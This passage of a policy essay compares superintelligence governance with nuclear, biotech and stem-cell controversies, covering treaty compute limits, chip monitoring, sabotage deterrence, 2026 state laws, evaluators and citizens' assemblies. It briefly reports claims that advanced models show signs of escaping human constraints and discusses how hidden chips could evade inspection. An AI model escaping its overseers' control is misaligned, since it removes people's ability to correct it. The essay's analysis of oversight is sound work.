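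Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was overdetermined, meaning it had more than enough causes. The evidence about Stalin seems the strongest, because he decided to build the bomb before anyone had drafted a plan. It is not conclusive, since a government can also build a weapon to have something to trade, and historians know less about the Soviet side than the American one. If Zaidi and Dafoe are right, people drafting an AI treaty have little to learn from Baruch's mistakes, because a better draft would have failed too. They suggest that an agreement might have been possible if the two countries had been equally powerful, if Stalin had died in 1945, or if leaders had been far more worried about an arms race.

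### What the later treaties achieved

Some of these things had changed by 1963. Stalin was dead, both countries had hydrogen bombs, and the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments. The public was worried about fallout, which had poisoned the crew of a Japanese fishing boat after an American test in 1954. Researchers in St Louis were finding radioactive strontium in children's milk teeth.

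Talks on banning all nuclear tests began in 1958 but stalled over inspection. Instruments could not reliably distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites. By early 1963 they wanted seven visits a year, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered no more than three. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain avoided the problem by leaving underground tests out of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which they signed in Moscow on 5 August 1963. The treaty prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Each side could detect such tests with its own aircraft and instruments, so neither had to admit inspectors.

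The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty greatly reduced fallout but hardly slowed the arms race. The United States exploded more nuclear devices after 1963 than before. France and China refused to sign and tested in the open air until 1974 and 1980 respectively. The treaty was easy to accept partly because it prevented little of what the signatories' armed forces wanted to do.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is more ambitious and openly unequal. It defines nuclear-weapon states as those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency to show they are not diverting nuclear material. In return, Article IV recognises their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and Article VI commits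 all members, including the nuclear powers, to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. Washington and Moscow could agree on this because neither wanted West Germany, or a dozen smaller countries, to have the bomb. Countries without the bomb gained some assurance that their neighbours would not acquire it.

In March 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. By 2025 nine had them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason, since American pressure and protection did a great deal to stop South Korea and Taiwan. The treaty did not stop India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined, or North Korea, which joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Iraq belonged to the treaty and admitted inspectors throughout the 1980s while running a secret weapons programme, which the inspectors discovered only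 after the Gulf War of 1991. The nuclear powers' arsenals also grew, from roughly 40,000 warheads in 1968 to a peak of about 70,000 in the mid-1980s.

Signore Galilei's blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) tentatively concludes from this history that partial, targeted enforcement may be much more feasible than a single powerful monopoly on a dangerous technology. This reading is fair, but the world could survive partial success with nuclear weapons because a ninth nuclear power did not by itself cause a catastrophe. Non-proliferation might suit AI models that help terrorists make viruses. It would do little about a superintelligence that nobody can control, because any country still allowed to build one could cause the disaster.

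### The argument for a superintelligence treaty

The case for a treaty depends on four claims: rival states share the danger, their governments can come to see this, outsiders can monitor the inputs, and outsiders can detect cheating in time. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute shows what the rules might look like. Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders and Casar bill, and runs above 10²² would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025), or the equivalent, outside a monitored site.

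The draft agreement would impose the same prohibitions on every member, but a council initially consisting of only the United States and China would govern it. Other countries would have to join eventually. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years.

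The best objection to treating superintelligence as a shared danger is that a government confident of controlling it would see it as a prize. Suppose that a race between two countries ends in catastrophe for both with probability *p*, and that each then loses *L*. Otherwise the winner gains 1 and the loser loses 1. A country that puts its chance of winning at *q* can expect (1 − *p*)(2*q* − 1) − *pL* from racing, and zero from a treaty that both sides keep. If the rivals are evenly matched, *q* is one half and the first term is zero, so any risk of catastrophe makes the treaty better. But a country that puts its chance of winning at 90 per cent and the risk of catastrophe at 10 per cent will prefer to race unless catastrophe is more than about seven times as bad as losing. If it puts the risk at 1 per cent, catastrophe has to be about 79 times as bad.

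Most people would consider extinction much worse than that, so the argument still holds if leaders take the risk seriously. It is weakest when a leader is confident of winning and doubts the danger. Advocates can reply that such confidence is often misplaced, as it was in Washington before 1949. Scher and colleagues add that a government that isn't worried about losing control might still want a halt to prevent mass unemployment or a destabilising arms race.

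Leaders in 1946 had photographs of Hiroshima and still failed to agree on international control of nuclear weapons. The risk of an AI accident is harder to picture, and Zaidi and Dafoe describe it as subtle and dependent on theory. One reply is that governments can learn to recognize a danger, as they did between 1946 and 1963, and that a serious AI accident might teach them faster. But this assumes that they could recover from the accident. The Cuban missile crisis could change minds in Washington and Moscow because it ended without a nuclear attack.

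*Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) raises the familiar objection that AI's inputs are harder to monitor than nuclear ones, because nuclear energy needs specific, unevenly distributed materials while AI is mostly software. Scher and colleagues reply, as Miotti does, that the most advanced models depend on specialised chips from a few suppliers. Coalition governments would track new chips as they leave the factory and look for existing ones through sales records, power use, whistleblowers and inspections.

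Chips would then play the role that uranium played in the 1946 plans for nuclear control, but controlling them would become less effective as better software reduced the number needed to train a given model. An H100 can do about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second when training a model, so the 16 chips that anyone could keep unmonitored would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. If the computing power needed to reach a given capability kept halving every eight months, then after four years the same chips could produce an equally capable model in about four weeks.

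That is why the draft also restricts research on better training methods. This is the hardest part to enforce, because an idea can be kept in a notebook and gives off no heat that could be detected. Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews and whistleblowers to find forbidden research. These might well expose a large project, since dozens of people would know about it, but they would be less useful for finding a project of three people.

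Yearly inspections would be far too slow to catch cheating, because a thousand hidden H100s, worth about $31 million, could perform 10²⁴ operations in 29 days. The International Atomic Energy Agency aims to find out within about a month if a country diverts material that it could put straight into a bomb. Advocates of international control can answer that a model trained with that much computation would probably be far from superintelligent. Reaching 10²⁶ operations in the same 29 days would take 100,000 chips, which would cost about $3 billion and use some 140 megawatts of electricity. That would be hard to hide from satellites and electricity companies. How much margin this leaves depends on how much computation a dangerous system needs, and Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows.

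A government might also fear, as Stalin did, that inspectors would learn its secrets, because the same data centres may do military and commercial work. Scher and colleagues want chips with tamper-resistant mechanisms that could reveal whether a chip was training a new model or only running an existing one. Until engineers have developed these, inspectors would need continuous physical access to the chips. The draft's sponsors concede that this could leak sensitive information, and that the treaty would mean giving up America's lead and some of the benefits of better AI.

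### Sabotage instead of a treaty

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think that rivals might restrain each other without first agreeing on a treaty. Their idea, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, applies nuclear deterrence to the development of superintelligence. Rivals would threaten to sabotage any bid for dominance, starting with espionage and covert cyberattacks and going as far as bombing data centres if those failed. They argue that the great powers are already in roughly this position and should make it more stable, for instance by telling each other what would provoke an attack and by building data centres away from cities.

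Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to deter one another from developing superintelligence by threatening to sabotage rival projects. The plan's main attraction is that it doesn't require trust. But nuclear deterrence discourages governments from using weapons, and a missile launch is hard to mistake for anything else. This plan would have to deter development, which happens gradually in data centers that also serve ordinary customers. A government might attack too late, or attack a harmless project and start a war.

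In the late 1940s several American generals favoured a preventive strike on the Soviet bomb programme, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening war. Truman never ordered a strike. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute this partly to the public being tired of war. The armed forces also had only 13 atomic bombs at the end of 1947 and did not know where to aim them. Data centres are easier to find from the air than Soviet bomb facilities were, though a photograph does not show what the chips are doing. Even a successful strike may not end a programme. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq moved to a larger secret programme that inspectors missed.

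Sabotage may therefore work better for enforcing a treaty than for replacing one. Scher and colleagues' draft would also let the coalition disrupt forbidden projects if sanctions failed. An agreed threshold would make it clearer what counted as a violation, and inspections would lower the risk of attacking the wrong building.

### Where governments stood in late 2026

The United States and China were talking, but not about a treaty like this. After President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Trump was already playing down what it might achieve. "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot," he told reporters on 26 September (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). His position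 appeared unchanged in early October, when The Star published *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), and again at the Shenzhen summit in November. A country that expected to win and thought the danger was a hoax would reason this way.

China's position is less clear. TRT World's *US puts Europe, China on notice over excessive AI regulation* reports that China was among about 60 signatories of a February 2025 statement in Paris calling for safe and trustworthy AI under international frameworks, and that the United States and Britain declined to sign. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay, "What practical challenges does global AI governance face?" It warned that the most advanced models were already showing signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan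 of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on the subject to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

The essay is good evidence that people close to the Chinese leadership may now discuss the danger openly, and therefore that governments can come to recognize it. It is much weaker evidence that China would accept limits. Stalin was building a bomb when he told an American journalist in October 1946 that strict international control was necessary. An offer to let foreign inspectors into a Chinese data centre would be more convincing, because China would have to give something up.

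Other governments have tried to begin without the two leading powers. On 9 November, French President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 leaders, researchers and executives by video. Six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warning of problems and shut systems down when things go wrong. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

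Some governments at the meeting also held back. Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the leaders of Britain and Japan joined the discussion, but none of their countries was among the six. The French announcement contained no timetable or penalties, as Libnanews notes in *International security of the AI* (2026). The Paris Call is therefore a set of shared promises, not international control. It could still be useful if the companies publish their test results in the same format, because any later treaty would need agreed ways of testing models.

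On 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked member states to develop a framework for managing the risks of AI "within the next year", with independent and credible oversight (Arab News, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). He suggested starting with common safety standards, a system for assessing risks and minimum requirements for outside oversight (Digi24, *Șeful ONU cere un mecanism internațional pentru controlul riscurilor inteligenței artificiale*). In September he had supported holding a world summit on AI "at the right moment" (Business Standard, *UN chief urges AI rivals to cooperate, warns against 'race on safety'*). His term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to persuade governments to act on these proposals. Britain plans to make AI a priority when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

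A year is a short time to negotiate a nuclear agreement. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened almost four years after President Eisenhower proposed it, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty took about ten years from Ireland's first proposal at the UN. But after five years of failed talks, negotiators in Moscow finished the test ban in less than two weeks in July 1963, because by then both superpowers wanted an agreement and had dropped the part they could not agree on.

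## Where superintelligence differs and what governments can still learn

AI systems differ from warheads and genetically engineered seeds in many ways, but only some of these differences change what governments can learn from the earlier controversies.

### Five controversies compared

The table describes the earlier technologies at the height of their controversies, and superintelligence as of late 2026.

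| Technology | Who builds it | Has it done harm? | Benefit to ordinary users | Physical inputs to control | Definable line | Rivalry between states | Can an error be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Governments | Yes, since 1945 | None directly | Uranium and plutonium | Clear for tests, blurred for fuel | Intense | Not after a nuclear war |
| Recombinant DNA | Universities, then companies | No | None at first, medicines later | Laboratories and bacteria | Yes, by type of experiment | Slight | Perhaps not, if a microbe spread |
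| GM crops | Companies | None shown from eating them | Small | Seeds | Yes, until gene editing | Over trade | Mostly, though genes can spread |
| Embryonic stem cells | Universities and companies | Only if embryos have moral status | Hoped-for treatments | Embryos | Yes, 14 days | Slight | A policy can, a destroyed embryo cannot |
| Superintelligence | Companies | Not yet built, though weaker AI has | Possibly enormous | Advanced chips, for now | Disputed | Intense | Perhaps not |

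Superintelligence has most in common with nuclear weapons, but companies rather than governments are building the AI. None of the earlier technologies combined private developers with intense rivalry between states. Under a treaty, a government can limit its own arsenal by giving an order, but to limit AI it would also have to make its companies comply.

### The differences that change a lesson

AI executives warn that their products might kill everyone, a warning Monsanto never gave European shoppers about its maize. In 2025 Amodei put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at one in four, according to the Associated Press. By September 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had asked Washington to support an international slowdown, as Landemore and Tang note in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026).

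Tobacco and asbestos companies hid dangers and fought disclosure, but AI companies have been more willing to disclose. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported a state bill on the most powerful models, which passed the Illinois senate by 52 votes to 5 and the house by 110 to none. The bill required published safety plans and audits but set no limit on what a company could build. Governments can therefore expect less resistance to transparency than history suggests, but they should not assume that AI companies will accept limits as readily.

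A consumer revolt like the one against GM food in Europe is unlikely against AI as a whole, because so many people already use it. OpenAI's ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026, according to Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. European shoppers could reject GM food with little change to their diet, but people who use AI every day would notice if it disappeared. A revolt against superintelligence is more plausible, because nobody uses it yet. Many AI users may still favour strict rules. In a Swiss survey in EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), 62 per cent of respondents were satisfied with the AI tools they had used, and 70 per cent wanted public authorities to regulate AI's development strictly.

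Biologists stopped the riskiest recombinant DNA experiments, which gave regulators time to write the federal guidelines that arrived two years later. AI companies keep working while legislators write rules. Currie, Schlagwein and colleagues call this the pacing problem in *Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks*. The Illinois law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its audits begin in January 2028, 18 months after the governor signed it. If the computing power needed for a given ability keeps halving every eight months, a company could by then match a 10²⁶-operation model of July 2026 with about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, well under the threshold. The largest developers will probably still be over it, but smaller ones could have models as capable as the 2026 one without being audited.

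Governments today disagree about whether superintelligence is dangerous, whereas in 1946 they agreed on what atomic bombs did. They may therefore do better with rules that people can support for different reasons. For example, someone who fears extinction and someone who fears ordinary hacking can both want companies to report serious incidents. The word "superintelligence" may also make agreement harder. Edward Parson, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, argues in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that debates tend to polarise when one name covers many different activities, and gives AI as an example.

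Finally, an AI system can take part in the debate about AI. Officials already use such systems to summarise what the public tells them. Vietnam Investment Review's *Policy brief analyses 50 global AI citizen participation initiatives* (2026) describes 50 cases in 22 countries, including a consultation in Cambridge, England, where an AI tool roughly halved the time officials needed to analyse the responses. This could help governments hear from far more people than they did in the hearings of the 1970s.

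It also gives the companies a new kind of influence. Landemore cites an investigation by The Economist of 25 leading models, whose answers often expressed more extreme values than those of the average person in 88 countries and tended to cover a narrower range of opinion than people do. If officials used those models to summarise a consultation on AI, the summaries might unintentionally leave out minority views. Landemore used Anthropic's Claude to test some claims in her essay, as its editors disclosed. That is harmless in one essay with human editors, but a government that used AI to summarise consultations on a large scale would need people to check the summaries against the original responses.

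### Whether there is any precedent

In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence would cause human extinction. In an online supplement, *Won't AI differ from all the historical precedents?*, they answer yes and list ten contrasts with nuclear weapons. Bombs do not copy themselves, improve themselves or make plans. Engineers can calculate roughly how powerful a bomb will be before they build it. A nuclear war would probably leave survivors, and world leaders work hard to avoid one. Above all, Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity will have only one attempt at superintelligence, whereas engineers everywhere can learn from a reactor that explodes.

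They concede that AI could be easier to manage in one respect. Nobody can choose the physics of a reactor, but people who fully understood AI could choose how a system thinks. They add that nobody is anywhere near understanding AI that well.

The historians in Issues in Science and Technology accept that no past case is a perfect analogy, but argue that studying several cases side by side helps to identify realistic options. There is good reason to agree, because most of the ten contrasts concern the machine, while many historical lessons are about the people who govern it. If officials who promote an industry tend to regulate it leniently, they will probably do so whether it builds nuclear reactors or AI systems that make plans.

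Two of the contrasts concern people's attitudes. The world agrees that nuclear weapons are deadly, and its leaders treat nuclear war as unacceptable. But the fear that made the test ban possible took years to develop, so attitudes to AI could change too. The argument that there is only one attempt is a much stronger objection to relying on past cases, because many safety rules exist only because something went wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that analogies can apply "in narrow ways", which leaves room for most of what the historians want to do. The two sides disagree mainly about whether narrow lessons would be enough to prevent a catastrophe, which historical evidence cannot settle.

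Stanford Social Innovation Review's *A Historical Model for AI Regulation and Collaboration* favors a comparison with the Human Genome Project, the international effort that mapped human DNA between 1990 and 2003, over one with nuclear weapons. Governments and a charity paid for most of that work, so they could require scientists to share their data and set money aside to study the ethical consequences. Governments don't have this leverage over AI companies funded by private investors.

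### When to set limits

The British scholar David Collingridge described a problem of timing, now known as Collingridge's dilemma, in *The social control of technology* (1980). While a technology is new, governments can change its course cheaply, but they do not know enough about its effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are clear, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing course is slow and expensive.

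The lie detector became entrenched in this way even though judges distrusted it. An American court refused to admit its results in a murder trial in 1922. By 1983, according to Issues in Science and Technology, employers were giving job applicants more than a million tests a year. Congress banned most private employers from using lie detectors in 1988, so late control was possible, but it came more than sixty years after the court's decision.

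In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling point out that people often cite the dilemma but neglect Collingridge's answer to it. He wanted governments to choose technologies and policies whose mistakes they could find quickly and correct cheaply, rather than try to predict better. He was wary of technologies that came in large units, took years to build, cost a great deal upfront and needed specialised infrastructure. The data centres that train advanced AI have all of these features.

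He also described a "hedging circle" in the energy industry. Planners expect demand to grow, so they build large power stations. Customers then use the extra electricity, which seems to prove the planners right. AI companies could enter a similar circle. They build data centres because they expect demand for AI, and once the centres are running, they have a strong incentive to find uses for them.

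Parson's review of four decades of regulation suggests that the dilemma is real but that governments can sometimes overcome it. They did well when they already understood how a technology could cause harm, as with pollution from a new kind of factory. They also did well with civil aviation and nuclear power, where a few competent organisations ran the systems and everybody accepted the need for strict precautions. They struggled when the harm arose in an unfamiliar way or depended on how millions of people would use an invention. AI resembles the difficult cases in both respects, although, as with aviation and nuclear power, the number of organisations involved is small, since few can build the most advanced models.

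For such cases Parson proposes that governments act before they know exactly which controls they need, and keep the power to tighten, loosen or redirect them as they learn. A simple calculation shows when this makes sense. Suppose a limit costs society *C* a year, and researchers will know after *T* years whether the technology is dangerous. Imposing the limit now, and lifting it if the technology proves safe, costs about *CT*. Waiting for the evidence leads to an average loss of *pwL*, where *p* is the probability that the technology is dangerous, *w* is the probability that a dangerous technology causes disaster before the evidence arrives, and *L* is the loss from that disaster. The early limit is better if *pwL* is greater than *CT*. If *p* is 10 per cent, *w* is 50 per cent and *T* is three years, the early limit is better when the loss from a disaster is more than 60 times the yearly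 cost of the limit.

The calculation also shows why the limit should be revisable, since a permanent one would mean losing *C* every year even if the technology were safe. But it assumes that evidence will arrive while the limit is in force. A complete halt might make *T* very long by preventing researchers from studying the systems they need to understand. A limit that stopped larger models but allowed safety research on existing ones would avoid much of this problem.

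Governments may also only ever loosen a limit, because companies that want a looser rule have money and lawyers, while the people who benefit from a strict one seldom organise. Legislators could make a limit tighten automatically unless the regulator publishes reasons to keep it unchanged. They could also name in advance the observations that would trigger a change. *Artificial Canaries* recommends identifying such early warning signs, partly to give the public time to discuss what it wants from AI. For superintelligence, one sign might be an AI system that completes most of a company's research without human help.

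Advocates of a lighter approach can point to industries that learned from their accidents. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois AI law on 6 July 2026, its House sponsor, Daniel Didech, said that governments had responded to cars, electricity and air travel with safeguards, not bans (NPR Illinois, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). He was broadly right, but many of those safeguards came after people had died. Congress created the Federal Aviation Administration in 1958, two years after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon and killed 128 people. Regulators could learn from such crashes because no single crash threatened the whole population.

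The lesson about timing therefore depends on whether people would recognize a dangerous AI system while they could still stop it. If they would, governments can begin with modest rules and tighten them after the first accidents. If they would not, governments have to set strict limits from the beginning and should loosen them only with positive evidence of safety.

### Who should regulate

In 1946 Congress created the civilian Atomic Energy Commission to run the American nuclear programme. The law gave the government a monopoly on nuclear materials, which kept private companies out of nuclear power. Congress ended this exclusion in 1954, and the commission then had to both encourage a nuclear power industry and protect the public from it.

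These duties soon conflicted. In 1956 a group of companies wanted to build an experimental reactor, Fermi 1, near Detroit. The commission's safety advisers reported that they did not know enough to be sure it would be safe there. The commission issued a construction permit anyway and at first withheld the advisers' report from the public. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in October 1966, though nobody was hurt.

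In 1971 a federal court ruled that the commission was not properly considering the environmental effects of reactors. The following year the commission held long public hearings on emergency cooling systems, at which engineers from its own laboratories questioned whether the systems would work. By then even some supporters of nuclear power wanted a separate regulator, because the public did not trust one that also promoted the technology. In October 1974 President Gerald Ford signed a law breaking up the commission. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over safety, and another agency took over research and promotion.

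Separating nuclear regulation from promotion did not solve everything. After part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, a presidential inquiry found that some of the old promotional attitude had survived in the new regulator. A regulator that is blamed for accidents but gets no credit for electricity may also become too cautious. In 2024, Congress told the US regulator not to restrict nuclear energy unnecessarily.

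The commission's divided loyalties did not lead to a disaster either. Parson calls the safety record of civilian nuclear power a remarkable success and puts the expected number of radiation deaths from Three Mile Island at zero. He credits several layers of protection and general agreement that the risks needed strict control. The history is therefore good evidence that a regulator with two jobs will lose the public's trust and may suppress bad news, but weaker evidence that it will cause a catastrophe.

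The FRONTIER Act could recreate the problem, because it would let the commerce secretary suspend dangerous AI work. The Commerce Department exists largely to promote American business, so the secretary might have to stop a product that the department was helping sell abroad. The separate department that Sanders and Casar propose would have less of this conflict.

While Congress decides, evaluators are working inside some companies by invitation. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that six METR employees would have access similar to its own staff's, and compared them to examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI agreed to similar arrangements with METR and three other organisations, and it can ask them to delay publication.

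For its November report on Anthropic, METR used internal data to estimate how fast the company's models were improving, which no outsider could have done without this access. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it might help other developers go faster. That may well be a good reason, but readers have to trust the two organisations' judgment that it is.

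Three states have instead imposed duties by law. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (Latham & Watkins, 2026) compares the three laws, which all cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of the heavier duties apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, who must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. A risk counts as catastrophic if a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, for example by helping someone make a weapon or by escaping its developer's control.

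| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with safety plans and audits from January 2028 |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Time to report if lives are in immediate danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Largest penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

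(NPR Illinois reports that New York requires a single audit, but Latham & Watkins find no such duty there.)

Under the Illinois law, auditors must have no financial interest in the developer, and their pay must not depend on what they find. They can see unredacted versions of the documents the law requires, and the developer must publish a summary of their report within 30 days. Every three months, large developers must also send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. This is important because a company might use its most dangerous model for research long before releasing it, or might never release it.

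The main weakness of the Illinois audit is that a company with a lax plan could pass, because the auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law, which largely means following its own plan. The company also chooses and pays its auditor, as companies do in finance, where Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts for years before Enron collapsed in 2001. The maximum penalty of $3 million is only 0.6 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company that must have an audit.

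Ninia Linero of TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, told legislators that without national standards, auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements. This is a fair criticism of the current law, though standards often develop only after somebody has to use them. Jeremy Kudon, who represents AI start-ups, called audits an "expensive requirement" for companies with few lawyers, according to Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026). But the revenue threshold exempts nearly all such companies. Finding qualified auditors may be harder than paying them. Latham & Watkins expects that accountants will often lack expertise in AI safety and safety researchers will lack auditing experience.

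METR's staff can investigate Anthropic's models, but only because the company allows it. An Illinois auditor will have a legal right of access but a much narrower task. The history of the Atomic Energy Commission suggests that the law should require deep access, and that a regulator separate from any agency that promotes AI should choose the evaluators.

Access of this kind could also make a slowdown easier to agree on. Landemore and Tang compare the companies to hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them keep to their posts. If any hunter leaves to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, the stag escapes. Suppose a company values a safe slowdown by everyone at 4 and the lead from racing at 1, and gets nothing if it slows down while others race. It should slow down if it thinks there is more than a 25 per cent chance that all the others will too. Evaluators can raise that estimate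 by confirming that rivals have kept their promises. But Landemore and Tang doubt that evaluators engaged by the companies, using risk thresholds the companies define, could reassure a rival, let alone a rival government.

The lesson about regulators holds only if a competent outsider with enough access can tell a safe AI system from a dangerous one. Reactor inspectors can measure temperature and pressure, but Nat Purser, whose institute supports compulsory audits, told the Associated Press that it was becoming harder to understand why AI models behave as they do. If auditors cannot recognise a dangerous system, their independence will not make anyone safer, and a regulator would have to rely on limits that do not require that judgement, such as a cap on the computing power used for training.

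### Whose views to hear

Opinion polls can show that people want AI regulation, but Frazier (2026) notes in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* that polls give only broad indications of how people might judge different proposals. A citizens' assembly is meant to provide more detail. Its organisers choose ordinary people partly by lot so that the group roughly resembles the population. The members hear from experts, discuss the subject for several days and make recommendations.

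The EPFL AI Center, part of a Swiss technical university, held one on AI in November 2025 with the University of Geneva. The organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected residents of French-speaking Switzerland. Of these, 734 answered a survey, and 177 were willing and able to give up two weekends. The organisers chose 40 by weighted lottery.

People who volunteer for four days of discussion differ from those who do not. About 49 per cent of the volunteers had a university-level education, compared with 44 per cent of all survey respondents, and a smaller share were on the political right. The lottery corrected for some of this, but not for the nine in ten people who never replied. People with no interest in AI were probably less likely to reply, in which case the assembly had too few of them.

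The members made 20 proposals, by the organisers' count. They wanted a federal office for AI, an independent body to audit companies' conduct, a label for work made by humans, and a tax on AI providers that cause lasting job losses. They also wanted to limit how far AI systems can make decisions on their own, and summed up their view as "AI, good servant, bad master". They did not propose a ban on superintelligence, although 63 per cent of respondents to the earlier survey were very or extremely concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable.

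By the end, the members had on average become more favourable to AI. They may simply have learned more about it, but the organisers may also have influenced them. The centre's Professor Marcel Salathé gave the introductory talk, and one of the proposals asked for lasting public funding for AI research at institutions including EPFL. The members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. This suggests that the organisers behaved fairly, but the members could not easily have noticed arguments that nobody presented to them. A second assembly with different speakers would have been a better test.

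The Swiss assembly is good evidence that ordinary people can discuss AI for four days and agree on detailed recommendations, but not that governments will act on them. France's climate convention of 2019–20 produced 149 proposals. President Macron had promised to pass them on "without filter", but he rejected some and his government weakened others. In Ireland, by contrast, an assembly's recommendation on abortion led to a 2018 referendum that changed the constitution. The review board in Cambridge, Massachusetts, also had influence, because the city council was ready to ban the research.

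AI companies have run consultations of their own. Landemore recounts that in 2023 Anthropic and a partner organisation collected principles from about 1,000 Americans and used them to train a model that was less biased in some areas than the standard version. Meta held online discussions with nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries about harassment in virtual reality. Landemore wants the companies to use their models to consult hundreds of millions of people within months, and governments to follow with slower assemblies where people meet each other, ending in a global one. The scale is attractive, but the companies would own the system that asked the questions and summarised the answers. In January 2026 Anthropic published new principles for Claude that a small internal team had written, which suggests that a company that consults the public once may not do so for later decisions.

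In *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (2026), the blogger Xiyue suggests that a citizens' assembly could meet before an emergency to set limits on what officials may do, and that another could later judge whether they had acted legitimately. The first assembly might decide, for example, how long a government could keep an AI service switched off without a vote in the legislature. Officials in a fast-moving incident would have no time to consult anyone, but they would already know what the public was likely to accept.

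This lesson holds only if the question is mainly about what people value and they can get a fair account of the facts. That was largely true of embryo research but is only partly true of superintelligence. An assembly could decide how much risk of catastrophe it would accept in return for faster medical progress, but it could not determine how large the risk was. If experts disagreed about that, the assembly's decision might depend on which of them the organisers had invited.
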